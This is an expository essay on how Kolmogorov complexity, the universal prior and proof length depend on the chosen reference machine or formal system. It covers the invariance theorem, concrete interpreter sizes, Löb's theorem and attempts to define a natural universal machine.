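# How measures of simplicity and proof length depend on the choice of formalism

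## Program length, proof length and the formalisms they are measured in

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov developed this idea in the 1960s. Proof complexity, a branch of mathematical logic, measures the difficulty of a theorem by the length of its shortest proof. Kurt Gödel published the earliest study of proof length in 1936.

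The length of a program for a string, or of a proof of a theorem, depends on a *formalism* that must be chosen before counting. The formalism is a reference machine and its encoding for programs, or a deductive system with axioms for proofs. Theorists have based several designs for idealised agents on these two lengths, so those designs also depend on the choice of formalism.

### Machines and programs

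Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to make precise what it means for a task to be computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* says that, intuitively, a task is computable if a machine can complete it by following a list of instructions. A *Turing machine* has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, given the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state, the table determines the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or ends the run. According to the Church–Turing thesis, some Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Ordinary programming languages, given enough memory, can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines.

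The table of rules is finite, so one can write it as a string of bits and give it to another machine. A *universal machine* can run any other machine's programs when given a suitable prefix. There are infinitely many universal machines, one for each way of encoding a machine as a string (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*). They all compute the same functions but differ in how many bits they need to specify a given function.

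Fix one universal machine U as the reference machine. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter describe a string of one thousand 9s with a loop in the style of the language C, `for(i=0;i<1000;i++) printf("9");`, which has 32 characters. A language with a repetition operator can describe the same string in 15 characters, with `print("9"*1000)`. If c is a string of one thousand random digits, its shortest description in either language will almost certainly be about as long as c itself, because there is no pattern to exploit. But someone could design a third language in which the letter j stands for c, so that `print j` describes c in seven characters. Any translator from the third language back to the first must then contain c in full. For any two universal machines,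 the complexities they assign to a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

A set of programs is *prefix-free* if no program in it is the beginning of another, so a machine reading bits one at a time needs no marker to show where a program ends. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, but {0, 1, 01} is not, because 01 begins with 0. If each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance that the tosses begin with a given program p is 2^(−length(p)). No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs from a prefix-free set, so these chances add up to at most 1, which lets program lengths serve as probabilities. For {0, 10, 110, 111} the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, while for {0, 1, 01} the sum is 5/4.

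The *universal prior* uses them in that way. Feed U with coin tosses and ask how likely its output is to begin with x:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x

A program is minimal here if it no longer produces x when any bits are cut off its end. K_U is defined using only programs that print x and stop, whereas M_U also includes programs that print x and continue, perhaps forever. M_U therefore suits prediction, where x is the data so far and more data will come. The predicted chance that the next bit is 1 is M_U(x1) divided by M_U(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

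Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs by counting, so it does not have to be a separate assumption. They suppose that some program of at most ℓ bits produces the data, and give each of the 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ the same weight. A program of length k can be padded to length ℓ in 2^(ℓ−k) ways, all with the same output, so its total weight is 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^(−k). A 10-bit program therefore gets about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. Which programs are short depends on the reference machine.

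A second way to build such a prior is to list every computable hypothesis ν, including those that assign probabilities instead of fixing a single outcome, and give each the weight 2^(−K_U(ν)). The two constructions agree up to a multiplicative constant, and both are called "universal priors".

### Theories and proofs

A *theory* is a set of axioms in a formal language. A *deductive system* is a set of rules for building proofs from axioms, usually together with some purely logical axioms. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem. An algorithm must be able to check whether a given list is a proof. T ⊢ A means that the theory T has a proof of the sentence A, and T ⊬ A means that it has none.

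Deductive systems differ in their balance of axioms and rules. A *Hilbert system* has a long list of logical axioms and very few rules, mainly modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Gerhard Gentzen's *sequent calculus* has a single kind of axiom and many rules.

*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, is the theory that appears most often in this subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a scheme with one axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine.

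Two common measures of a proof are *symbol length*, the number of symbols written, and *step length*, the number of lines or inferences. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, reserves "length" for the symbol count, while Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, calls it "size". Buss (2021) notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel's 1936 paper counted steps. A proof has at least as many symbols as lines, and can have far more. PA writes the number n as 0 with n successor signs, so the line stating 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000 is one step but contains more than two million symbols.

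For a small case of dependence on axioms, take 2 + 2 = 4. Write S for "successor of", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. PA has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). Two uses of the second and one of the first give

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0

and a full proof adds the logical steps that put equals in place of equals. Now add the sentence SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 to PA as a further axiom. The new theory has exactly the theorems of the old one, because the addition was already provable. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has shrunk to one line.

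Real formal libraries show the same effect on a larger scale. In Metamath's *2p2e4* (1999), an entry in a public database of computer-checked mathematics, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 takes ten lines, but most of them cite earlier results. Metamath gives the total as 26,323 steps when every citation is followed back to the axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets. The total is so large mainly because 2 and 4 are complex numbers in that library, and the complex numbers have to be constructed first. Anarcocap-socdem (2024) repeated the count in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, an April post to the project's mailing list, and got 12,178. Mario Carneiro replied that the library had meanwhile separated the real numbers from their construction, so the proof could start from their basic properties as axioms. Both figures count steps in the proof the library contained at the time, and nobody has shown that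 either proof is the shortest possible.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Formulas in the language of PA can express facts about PA's own proofs. Each formula A is assigned a code number, written ⌜A⌝, and there is an arithmetical formula Prov(⌜A⌝) that is true exactly when PA proves A. The sentence Con(PA), short for ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), expresses that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. Con(T) is the corresponding sentence for another theory T.

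*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* concerns any theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T)

*Löb's theorem* answers a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb found that PA can prove "if A is provable, then A" only in the trivial case where it already proves A:

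if PA ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then PA ⊢ A

Henkin's sentences are therefore all provable. Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, but PA cannot prove every instance of that fact, which may seem odd at first. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this gap as a problem of self-trust.

Gödel's theorem for PA follows from Löb's when A is 0 = 1. Suppose PA proved that 0 = 1 is not provable. Then it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", since a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

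Both theorems are about provability in a particular theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Gödel's results as being about truths that can't be proved in any system, since an unprovable sentence can always be added as a new axiom. For example, PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA) in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

### Changes of notation and changes of power

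Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to PA as an axiom leaves the set of theorems unchanged. This is a change of notation in a broad sense, because it can affect the length of proofs but not what can be proved. Adding Con(PA) is also a matter of one extra axiom, but it increases deductive power by allowing proofs of theorems that PA does not have.

Notation can have a large effect on length. Bourbaki, a collective of mainly French mathematicians, defined the number 1 in its treatise on set theory by an expression that looks short only because it uses abbreviations. Solovay (1998) calculated that it has about 4.5 × 10^12 symbols when every abbreviation is written out. The figure rises to about 2.4 × 10^54 with Kuratowski's definition of an ordered pair in place of Bourbaki's original treatment, though both support the same mathematics. Reusing earlier results matters as much. The 26,323 steps of the older Metamath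 proof of 2 + 2 = 4 would become about 7.4 × 10^28 if each application of a general theorem were replaced by a new derivation of the particular case.

Every change of reference machine for measuring program length is a change of notation, because all universal machines can output the same strings. Proof length differs because a change of formalism can also change the theory's power. When a theory gains enough power, no computable function bounds the length of proofs in the old theory in terms of the length of proofs of the same theorems in the new one.

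### What agent designs do with these lengths

Predicting by Bayes' rule requires a prior, the weights assigned to hypotheses before any data arrive. Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every computable hypothesis and weights each by the length of its shortest program. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reconciling Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's refusal to discard any explanation that fits. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, puts such a prior on the environments it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

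An agent can use proof length to limit a proof search. It might look for a proof, in PA for example, that a certain action leads to a certain payoff, and give up once it has tried every proof below some length. A search with a limit on symbols must end, because only finitely many proofs have at most n symbols from a finite alphabet. Limiting the number of steps doesn't guarantee this, because a single step can be arbitrarily long.

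Proof length has also served as a test for *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematically determined fact were different. An example is a claim about what would have followed had an agent output "right", when the agent is a fixed program that in fact outputs "left". Ordinary logic is of little help here, because once a theory refutes "the program outputs right", it proves every conditional that begins with those words, including both that going right leads to a fortune and that it leads to ruin. One response is to trust consequences that follow from "right" by a short proof over those that need a longer proof through the contradiction. The choice of formalism could then affect which counterfactuals are true, whereas in a proof search it affects what the agent finds before it gives up.

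## The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

The fixed limit on how far two universal machines can disagree about complexity comes from the *invariance theorem*, whose proof takes a few lines. Let U and V be universal machines. Some prefix q lets U run V's programs, so U(qp) = V(p) for every program p. Take the shortest program p that makes V output x. Its length is K_V(x), and the program qp makes U output x, so

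K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c = length(q)

The prefix q is an interpreter for V written in U's language. The same q works for every x, so c does not depend on x. A second prefix lets V run U's programs, which gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged and a constant c′. The two complexities of x therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and c′. The prefix lengths c and c′ are *compiler constants*, and one can be very small while the other is very large.

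The proof needs a prefix of fixed length. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows what happens without one. Let U′ run a program w of U only when the input is w written twice, and print 0 on any other input. U′ can compute everything that U can, but every program is twice as long. The complexity of every string except 0 doubles, so the difference between the complexities on the two machines has no upper limit. No fixed prefix lets U′ run U's programs, so U′ is not universal in the sense that the theorem requires. Vitányi calls machines that meet this requirement "optimal". According to Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, the known exceptions are rather artificial, but it is still an open question when a natural model of computation would fail in the same way.

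Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this theory independently and published in 1964, 1965 and 1966 respectively. Kolmogorov later wrote, in a remark that Vitányi quotes, that he had come to similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before learning of Solomonoff's work. Chaitin began as a teenager, according to the foreword to *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1997). *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2011) credits the invariance theorem itself to Solomonoff.

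A constant number of bits in program length becomes a constant factor in the universal prior. The program qp on U is c bits longer than p on V, so it has 2^(−c) times the weight. Adding up over all of V's programs for x gives

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

and the same holds in the other direction with c′. If c is 10, the two priors can differ by a factor of about a thousand. If c is 100, which is less than 13 bytes of code, the factor can be about 10^30, and forecasts made from little data may then depend mostly on the choice of machine.

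### A machine built to print one string

The theorem puts no limit on how large c can be, because there is always another pair of machines with a larger one. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, has an example that works like the language in which the letter j stood for a thousand random digits. Start with some ordinary universal machine, U_nice. Toss a fair coin a million times and call the resulting string s. Then define a second machine, U_bad, as follows:

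- if the program is the single bit 0, print s;
- if the program is 1 followed by y, do whatever U_nice does with y.

U_bad is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for U_nice makes it a program for U_bad. The complexity of s is almost certainly close to a million bits on U_nice, and on U_bad it is one bit. The probability of getting s from a random program is about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than 1/2 on U_bad.

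These numbers are consistent with the theorem. The prefix that lets U_bad run U_nice's programs is one bit long. The prefix that lets U_nice run U_bad's programs has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long. Perhaps surprisingly, the two machines hardly differ on any other string, each of which is exactly one bit more complex on U_bad than on U_nice.

U_bad looks contrived, and Müller agrees that 2^(−1,000,000) seems the better answer. But nothing in the definition of a universal machine favours U_nice, so Müller looked for a mathematical sense in which some machines are more natural than others. U_bad does differ from U_nice in that its designer has to see s first. If the machine is chosen before the coins are tossed, the chance that s has a program shorter than 999,980 bits is less than one in a million on either machine.

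The same trick works for any finite set of strings. Let σ be a rule that rearranges the strings in the set and leaves all others alone. Let V run U and apply σ to whatever U prints. Then σ(x) has the same complexity on V as x has on U, so the strings have exchanged complexities. V is still universal because it can run any machine W by using U's prefix for the machine that runs W and then undoes σ. For any two strings, which one is simpler therefore depends on the choice of universal machine. Müller describes this kind of permutation as renaming the objects that the strings stand for.

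The compiler constant, however, has to cover a description of σ. Exchanging two arbitrary million-bit strings requires a table of about two million bits. A designer cannot avoid this by rearranging infinitely many strings with a short rule. If σ has a short program, then σ(x) is never much more complex than x on any one machine, because one can generate x and then apply σ. A change of machine can therefore change the complexity of finitely many strings by any amount, but a single bound holds for all the rest.

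The theorem is correspondingly weak for short strings. On any machine that can quote a string without much overhead, a program that quotes x is only a little longer than x, so the complexity of a 50-bit string is between zero and a little over 50. If c is 500, the theorem's guarantee that the complexities on two such machines differ by at most 500 adds nothing to these bounds.

### What no change of machine can alter

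A machine's designer can choose which strings have short programs, but not how many of them do. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs with fewer than n − k bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings have complexity below n − k. For instance, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. This argument uses only the number of possible programs, so it holds for every machine with no constant to add. U_bad can give s a short program only by using up one of the few that exist.

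Whether an infinite sequence is random also does not depend on the machine. An infinite sequence of bits is *algorithmically random* if, for some number d, its first n bits have complexity at least n − d for every n. (The programs here are prefix-free, for a reason explained below.) Switching to another machine can lower these complexities by at most c, so a sequence that passes the test with d on one machine passes it with d + c on the other. Building a sequence's first million bits into the machine raises d by about a million, which is still finite. The binary digits of π fail the test on every machine. A fixed program can print the first n of them once it has n, and writing n takes only about log n bits, so their complexity falls short of n by an amount that grows without limit. Zenil notes that definitions of randomness based on incompressibility, unpredictability and atypicality converge,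 which is another reason to think that the notion does not depend on an arbitrary choice.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute K_U(x) for any x. A second program could then compute the complexity of each string in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of a fixed part of length a, plus the number m. Writing m takes about log m bits, or twice that if the program must mark where m ends. With m equal to one million, the program has roughly a + 40 bits but prints a string whose shortest program has at least one million bits. If a is too large for this to be a contradiction, a larger m will produce one. The argument works for any universal machine U.

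Vitányi proves the stronger result that an algorithm that never gives a wrong value of K_U(x) can give a value for only finitely many strings x. However, K_U(x) can be approximated from above by running every program up to a little over the length of x for t steps and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t increases, this estimate never rises and eventually equals K_U(x), but no algorithm can determine when that has happened. Kolmogorov mentioned the uncomputability in 1965 without a proof. Vitányi thinks the first written proof was perhaps one by Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin in 1970.

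### Changes that cost more than a constant

The invariance theorem compares machines that read their programs under the same convention. Under one common convention, used for *plain* complexity, the machine is given the length of its program separately, as an operating system stores the length of a file. Under the other, used for *prefix* complexity, the machine accepts only prefix-free programs, which mark their own ends. Specifying where an n-bit program ends takes about log n bits. Prefix complexity can therefore exceed plain complexity by a term that grows with the length of the string, so no constant bounds the difference.

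John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a very small programming language, gives definite figures for this. Tromp's online notes, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, use one universal machine for both conventions. For plain complexity, the input ends in a marker that a program can recognise. For prefix complexity, it ends in an expression that never finishes evaluating, so a program that tries to read past its own end never halts. The plain complexity of x is at most length(x) + 4, because a four-bit program copies its input to its output. The prefix complexity of x is at most 338 plus the length of x in a code that marks its own end. That code puts the length of x before x, the length of that length before that, and so on, which adds 33 bits to a string of a million bits. The two bounds for such a string are therefore 1,000,004 and 1,000,371. Of the 367-bit difference, only the 33 bits added by the code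 increase as strings get longer.

This logarithmic term is why the definition of a random infinite sequence needs prefix-free programs. With plain programs, no sequence would count as random. Take the first k bits of any sequence, read them as a number m, and let y be the next m bits. A plain program can consist of a short fixed part followed by y. The machine can recover m from the length of y, and the first k bits from m, so the program doesn't need to include those bits. It therefore describes k + m bits using only about m bits, a saving of about k bits, and k can be arbitrarily large.

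Time limits break the theorem in a different way. Let K_U^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes U output x within t steps. Unlike K_U(x), this is computable, since one can run every candidate program for t steps and then stop. But an interpreter takes time as well as space. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a Turing machine with two tapes can simulate t steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about t log t steps. The inequality for time-limited complexity becomes

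K_U^(a·t·log t)(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + c

where a is another constant that depends on the two machines. A program that takes a million steps on V may need 20 million times a on U. If the limit is a million steps on both machines, that program doesn't count on U, and the best one that does count may be much longer. Someone who uses time-limited complexity has to choose a machine for its speed as well as for its language.

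### Interpreters that people have written

The constant between two particular machines is at most the length of the shortest known interpreter. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* describes concrete algorithmic information theory as the study of particular universal machines in order to replace unspecified constants with numbers. Before that paper added several, there were only two explicit universal machines with prefix-free programs, both Chaitin's.

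Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) presents very compact interpreters for two such languages. The lambda calculus is a notation in which every program is a function, built only by defining a function of a variable or applying one function to another. Tromp writes 00 for the first and 01 for the second, and a variable as a row of 1s followed by a 0. The universal machine in this language is 232 bits (29 bytes) long. It reads an encoded interpreter from the start of its input and runs that interpreter on the rest, so the constant for any other language is the length of an interpreter for it. Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands, is 829 bits long in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes.

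So any string with a Brainfuck program has a binary lambda program that is at most about 829 bits longer. That is very small by the standards of ordinary software, but a difference of 829 bits changes a string's prior probability by a factor of 2^829, a number with 250 digits. Tromp leaves writing a binary lambda interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers", so there is no figure for the constant in the opposite direction.

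Chaitin used LISP, a language in which programs and data are both nested lists, and invented a dialect of it for a course on the limits of mathematics. Several versions of the course material exist, and they prove the same inequalities with different constants. H(x) is his symbol for the prefix complexity of x, and |x| is the length of x.

| Version | H(x,y) ≤ H(x) + H(y) + … | H(x) ≤ 2\|x\| + … | H(x) ≤ \|x\| + H(\|x\|) + … |
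|---|---|---|---|
| *The Book* | 140 | 469 | – |
| *Alternative Version* | 56 | 168 | 525 |
| *Fourth Version* | 56 | 140 | 441 |

The middle column comes from a simple program that reads x with each bit doubled, so that 0101 is written as 00110011, and stops at an unequal pair of bits. Each character of a LISP program takes seven bits. The *Fourth Version* removes four parentheses from the program in the *Alternative Version*, which saves 28 bits and reduces the figure from 168 to 140. This is about as small as a change of formalism can be, but 28 bits still amount to a factor of more than 200 million in probability.

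All these figures are upper limits that a cleverer programmer could lower. Interpreters between small, general-purpose languages seem to need a few hundred bits, at least when the author tries hard to save space. That many bits make a negligible difference to the measured complexity of a million-bit file, but they can determine the result for a 50-bit string.

### Small machines and short strings

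Delahaye and Zenil proposed a way to estimate the complexity of very short strings, for which the constant would otherwise swamp the answer. It relies on Levin's *coding theorem*, which connects the length of the shortest program for a string with the chance that a random program prints it. Write m_U(x) for the probability that U, fed with coin tosses, prints x and stops. Then

K_U(x) = −log₂ m_U(x) + an error of at most a constant

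where K_U counts prefix-free programs. A string that many programs print must also have a short program. The *Coding Theorem Method* estimates m by running a huge number of small Turing machines and counting how often each string comes out.

A machine with n internal states and two symbols has a table of 2n rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule can specify any of 4n ordinary actions (write 0 or 1, move left or right, go to one of n states) or either of two halting actions (write 0 or 1 and stop), so there are exactly (4n + 2)^(2n) such machines. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 11,019,960,576 four-state machines in about nine days on a laptop, using symmetries to save time. Each machine started on a blank tape, and its output was the stretch of tape that its head had visited. Whether a machine halts is uncomputable in general, but the longest run of any four-state machine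 that halts is 107 steps, so a machine still running after that will never stop. The experiment produced 1,832 different strings, including every string of up to eight bits.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended this to five states. There are 22^10 such machines, or about 2.66 × 10^13. They used symmetries and skipped machines that obviously never halt, but the run still took 18 days on 25 processors. Nobody knew the longest halting run for five states until 2024 (it is 47,176,870 steps), so they stopped each machine after 500 steps. To check the effect of this cutoff, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. The full run produced 99,608 strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

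The two experiments largely agree. Across the 1,832 strings that both produced, the rank correlation is 0.9305, where 1 would mean an identical order. For strings of three to eight bits, the four-state frequencies account for 99.23% of the variation in the five-state ones. The strings that look simplest, such as 1111111 and 0000000, are the most frequent of their length. A related paper, *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012), reports that the estimates also agree with a more direct measure, the number of instructions that the machines use to produce a string. In Zenil's figures, the estimate rises from about 2.5 bits for strings that need one instruction to about 37.6 for those that need ten.

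This is good evidence that the results are stable as the sample of machines grows, but much weaker evidence that they are stable under a change of reference machine, because both experiments use the same kind of Turing machine, with the same alphabet, blank tape and output rule. The more relevant evidence is Zenil's report that the most frequent strings stay roughly the same under other models of computation and other language specifications. Chaitin, whom Zenil quotes, took this to mean that "most reasonable choices of formalisms" give consistent measures for short strings. That may well be true of the formalisms people have tried, but the permutation argument shows that it can't be true of all formalisms, so the claim depends heavily on which ones count as reasonable.

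Vitányi's main criticism is that the constant in the coding theorem is too large to support the experiments' estimates. The theorem's proof uses a special machine to decode a complicated code, and the constant includes the description of that machine, which Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits. The estimated complexities are mostly below 20, so the possible error is several times larger than the estimates themselves. Vitányi concludes that the method is "only suggestive" and cannot be proved correct as it stands.

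Delahaye and Zenil had acknowledged the constant but argued that it is common to all the values and so should not affect the order of the strings. This does not follow from the theorem, which only guarantees that the error for each string lies within a fixed range. If the error were 90 bits for one string and 10 for another, their order could easily be wrong. Zenil later replied more carefully, treating the smallness of the constant as an assumption to be tested by experiment. He also pointed out that compression programs, the usual alternative, do badly on short strings too. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not supply the missing proof.

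The method can also be understood as an average over machines. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) uses random Turing machines to compute a "mean complexity", as a way around having infinitely many complexities, one for each universal machine. An average still depends on how one weights the machines. Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2015) make the weighting explicit in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations*. They encode each machine as a prefix-free string that gives its number of states, its blank symbol and its position in a list. For a five-state machine, the string is 51 bits long. With this encoding, leaving out all machines with more than k states changes the probabilities by at most 2^(−k) in total.

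They also prove that the resulting measure is computable. The output includes every cell that the head has visited, so a machine that prints a short string can pass through only a limited number of configurations and must either halt within a known time or repeat itself forever. But a computable measure cannot be universal, as Soler-Toscano and Zenil acknowledge, and the invariance theorem does not apply to it. Zenil accordingly lists several claims that the method does not prove, including that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is controlled, and that the ranking of strings is robust.

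## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Almost everyone would agree that U_bad, with its million random bits built in, is an unnatural choice of reference machine. A criterion that excluded such machines and left only one machine, or a group of very similar ones, would remove most of the arbitrariness from Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior. Theorists have tried to base such a criterion on the lengths of compilers, on physics and on averages over all machines.

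### Short compilers

Hutter's *short compiler assumption* is that any two natural universal machines can run each other's programs with short prefixes. To use this as a test, people would agree on a machine U and accept any other machine V that has a compiler of at most k bits in each direction. Both directions matter because U_bad can run programs for U_nice, the ordinary machine it was built from, with a one-bit prefix, and it fails the test only because U_nice needs a prefix longer than k bits to run programs for U_bad.

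An accepted machine's complexities differ from those on U by at most k bits, so two accepted machines differ from each other by at most 2k. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 machines can pass the test, because each prefix q determines the machine that U imitates after reading it, and there are only that many strings of at most k bits. If k is 10, the limit is 2,047 machines. But the interpreters people have written, such as Tromp's for Brainfuck, tend to need hundreds of bits, so a realistic k would need to be much larger than 10. If k is 1,000, an accepted machine's prior could differ from U's by a factor of 2^1000.

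The more serious problem is that the test needs a natural machine to start from, which leads to a regress. If everyone had agreed on U_bad, the test would accept other machines with the same million bits built in and reject U_nice. The pattern of compiler lengths can't settle which starting point is right either. Let σ be a computable permutation of the set of strings, and let σ∘U be the machine that applies σ to each output of U. If U(qp) = V(p), then σ(U(qp)) = σ(V(p)), so the same prefix q lets σ∘U run the programs of σ∘V. Every group of machines with short compilers between them therefore has relabelled copies with compilers of exactly the same lengths.

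Real programming languages have fairly short interpreters for one another, which is some evidence for Hutter's assumption. However, the people who design these languages have similar training and purposes, so the short interpreters may mostly reflect those similarities.

### Machines that emulate one another at random

Müller tried to avoid the need for an agreed reference machine by considering all universal machines together. After a machine C reads a bit b, it behaves like the machine D defined by D(y) = C(by) for every further input y. If C is universal, at least one of the two machines it can become by reading 0 or 1 is also universal. Müller used these transitions to define a random walk on the universal machines. If both bits lead to a universal machine, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one does, the walk takes that one.

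The hope was that the walk would rarely visit unnatural machines, because they are hard to emulate. From U_bad, the walk goes directly to U_nice, since the other bit leads to a machine that can only print s. Returning to U_bad would require a specific sequence of about a million bits.

A *stationary distribution* for the walk is a set of probabilities μ, adding up to 1, that one more step leaves unchanged:

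μ(U) = Σ μ(V) × (the chance of a step from V to U), summed over all universal V

If the walk has a stationary distribution μ, then μ(U) is the share of time the walk spends at machine U in the long run, wherever it starts. One could then define the probability of a string x without choosing a machine, by averaging m_U(x) over all machines U with weights μ(U).

There is no stationary distribution on the set of all universal machines. Müller's proof uses a machine M_1 that divides its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. When M_1 finds a block containing only zeros, it runs an ordinary universal machine U on the rest of the input. If it finds no such block, it prints a 1 for each complete block. Let M_i be the machine that M_1 becomes after reading i − 1 blocks that each contain a 1. Each M_i is universal, because i zeros turn it into U. No two of them are the same,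 because M_i prints i − 1 ones when it gets no further input.

At M_i, the next i bits are all zeros with probability 2^(−i), and otherwise the walk arrives at M_(i+1). The chance that a walk from M_1 goes on like this forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

so with at least that probability it never returns to M_1. Such a walk is called *transient*. Every universal machine can reach every other, so if one of them has this property, they all do, and the long-run probability of each is zero. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus, because what it mostly emulates is slightly altered copies of itself.

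His other proof relabels the machines' outputs using a rule σ. If a bit takes C to D, it also takes σ∘C to σ∘D, so relabelling every output leaves the transitions unchanged. The walk can have only one stationary distribution, so C and σ∘C would have to be equally probable. There are infinitely many such rules, and a universal machine can print every string, so they produce infinitely many different machines from C. Their equal probabilities must all be zero, because otherwise they would add up to more than 1.

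The same symmetry applies to strings, where it would make 10111 as probable as 01000. That seems reasonable, but it would also make a million zeros as probable as any given string of a million random bits. So even if a prior with this symmetry existed, it could not favour simple strings.

Müller found smaller sets of machines that have a stationary distribution. One such set is defined by a short "reset" word u and a suitable universal machine U, and includes only machines that switch to U whenever u appears in their input. At any point in the random walk, the next input bits form u with probability 2^(−length(u)), so the long-run probability of U is at least that value, or 1/4 for a two-bit word. The set can still contain infinitely many machines, but the result depends on the choice of u and U. Müller also proves that relabelling the outputs of any set with a stationary distribution produces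 another such set, so none can be singled out as the natural one.

### Other transition probabilities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, discussed Müller's result at a workshop on logical uncertainty. One participant pointed out that his walk penalises machines that are hard to emulate but not machines that are bad at emulating others. M_1 benefits from this, and some natural changes to the transition probabilities remove that benefit.

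Two other researchers then proved a stronger negative result. They allowed any transition probabilities that give every possible emulation a positive chance and treat relabelled machines alike. No walk of this kind is certain to return to its starting point, so none has a stationary distribution. Adding a jump to one particular machine, with probability 1/2 at every step, would force the walk to return, but this requires choosing that machine and breaks the symmetry between relabelled machines.

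One objection in the discussion that followed was that the symmetry condition is too strong, because someone who starts from a needlessly complicated machine should not expect the world to look the same as it does from a simple one. The condition could be weakened to hold only on average over relabellings, with weights determined together with the walk. Nobody had a derivation of those weights, although the proposer thought it plausible that a canonical one exists.

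Another idea was to give up the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 and use only their ratios. Write d(U, V) for the length of the shortest prefix that lets U run V's programs, and give each machine the score

score(U) = Σ 2^(−d(U,V) − d(V,U)), summed over all universal V

This score rewards short compilers in both directions, much like Hutter's assumption, but needs no agreed machine. Its inventor soon found a flaw in it. An artificial machine that builds up many internal states, and can be reset from any of them with at most two bits, comes close to the highest possible score of 3 because it is good at encoding variations of itself, as M_1 was. The score is also far from unique, because a transient walk of this type is consistent with many others.

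The last suggestion was to consider machines that have no output and either halt or run forever, so there are no outputs to relabel. But no probability distribution on these machines can vary continuously with the finite parts of the network of emulations around them. The proposer considered the question open and found this notion of continuity awkward, since a simple machine with a tiny but complicated change should be much less probable than the original.

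### Must every attempt fail?

Müller argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to get rid of the constants in Kolmogorov complexity must fail, including attempts that don't involve random walks. To measure the complexity of a physical state, such as the arrangement of the particles in a box of gas, someone must first encode it as a string. One person might list the positions first and another the velocities. Their encodings differ by a computable rearrangement of strings, so they may get different complexities for the same state. Even reading a Turing machine's output off its tape requires choosing among several possible rules.

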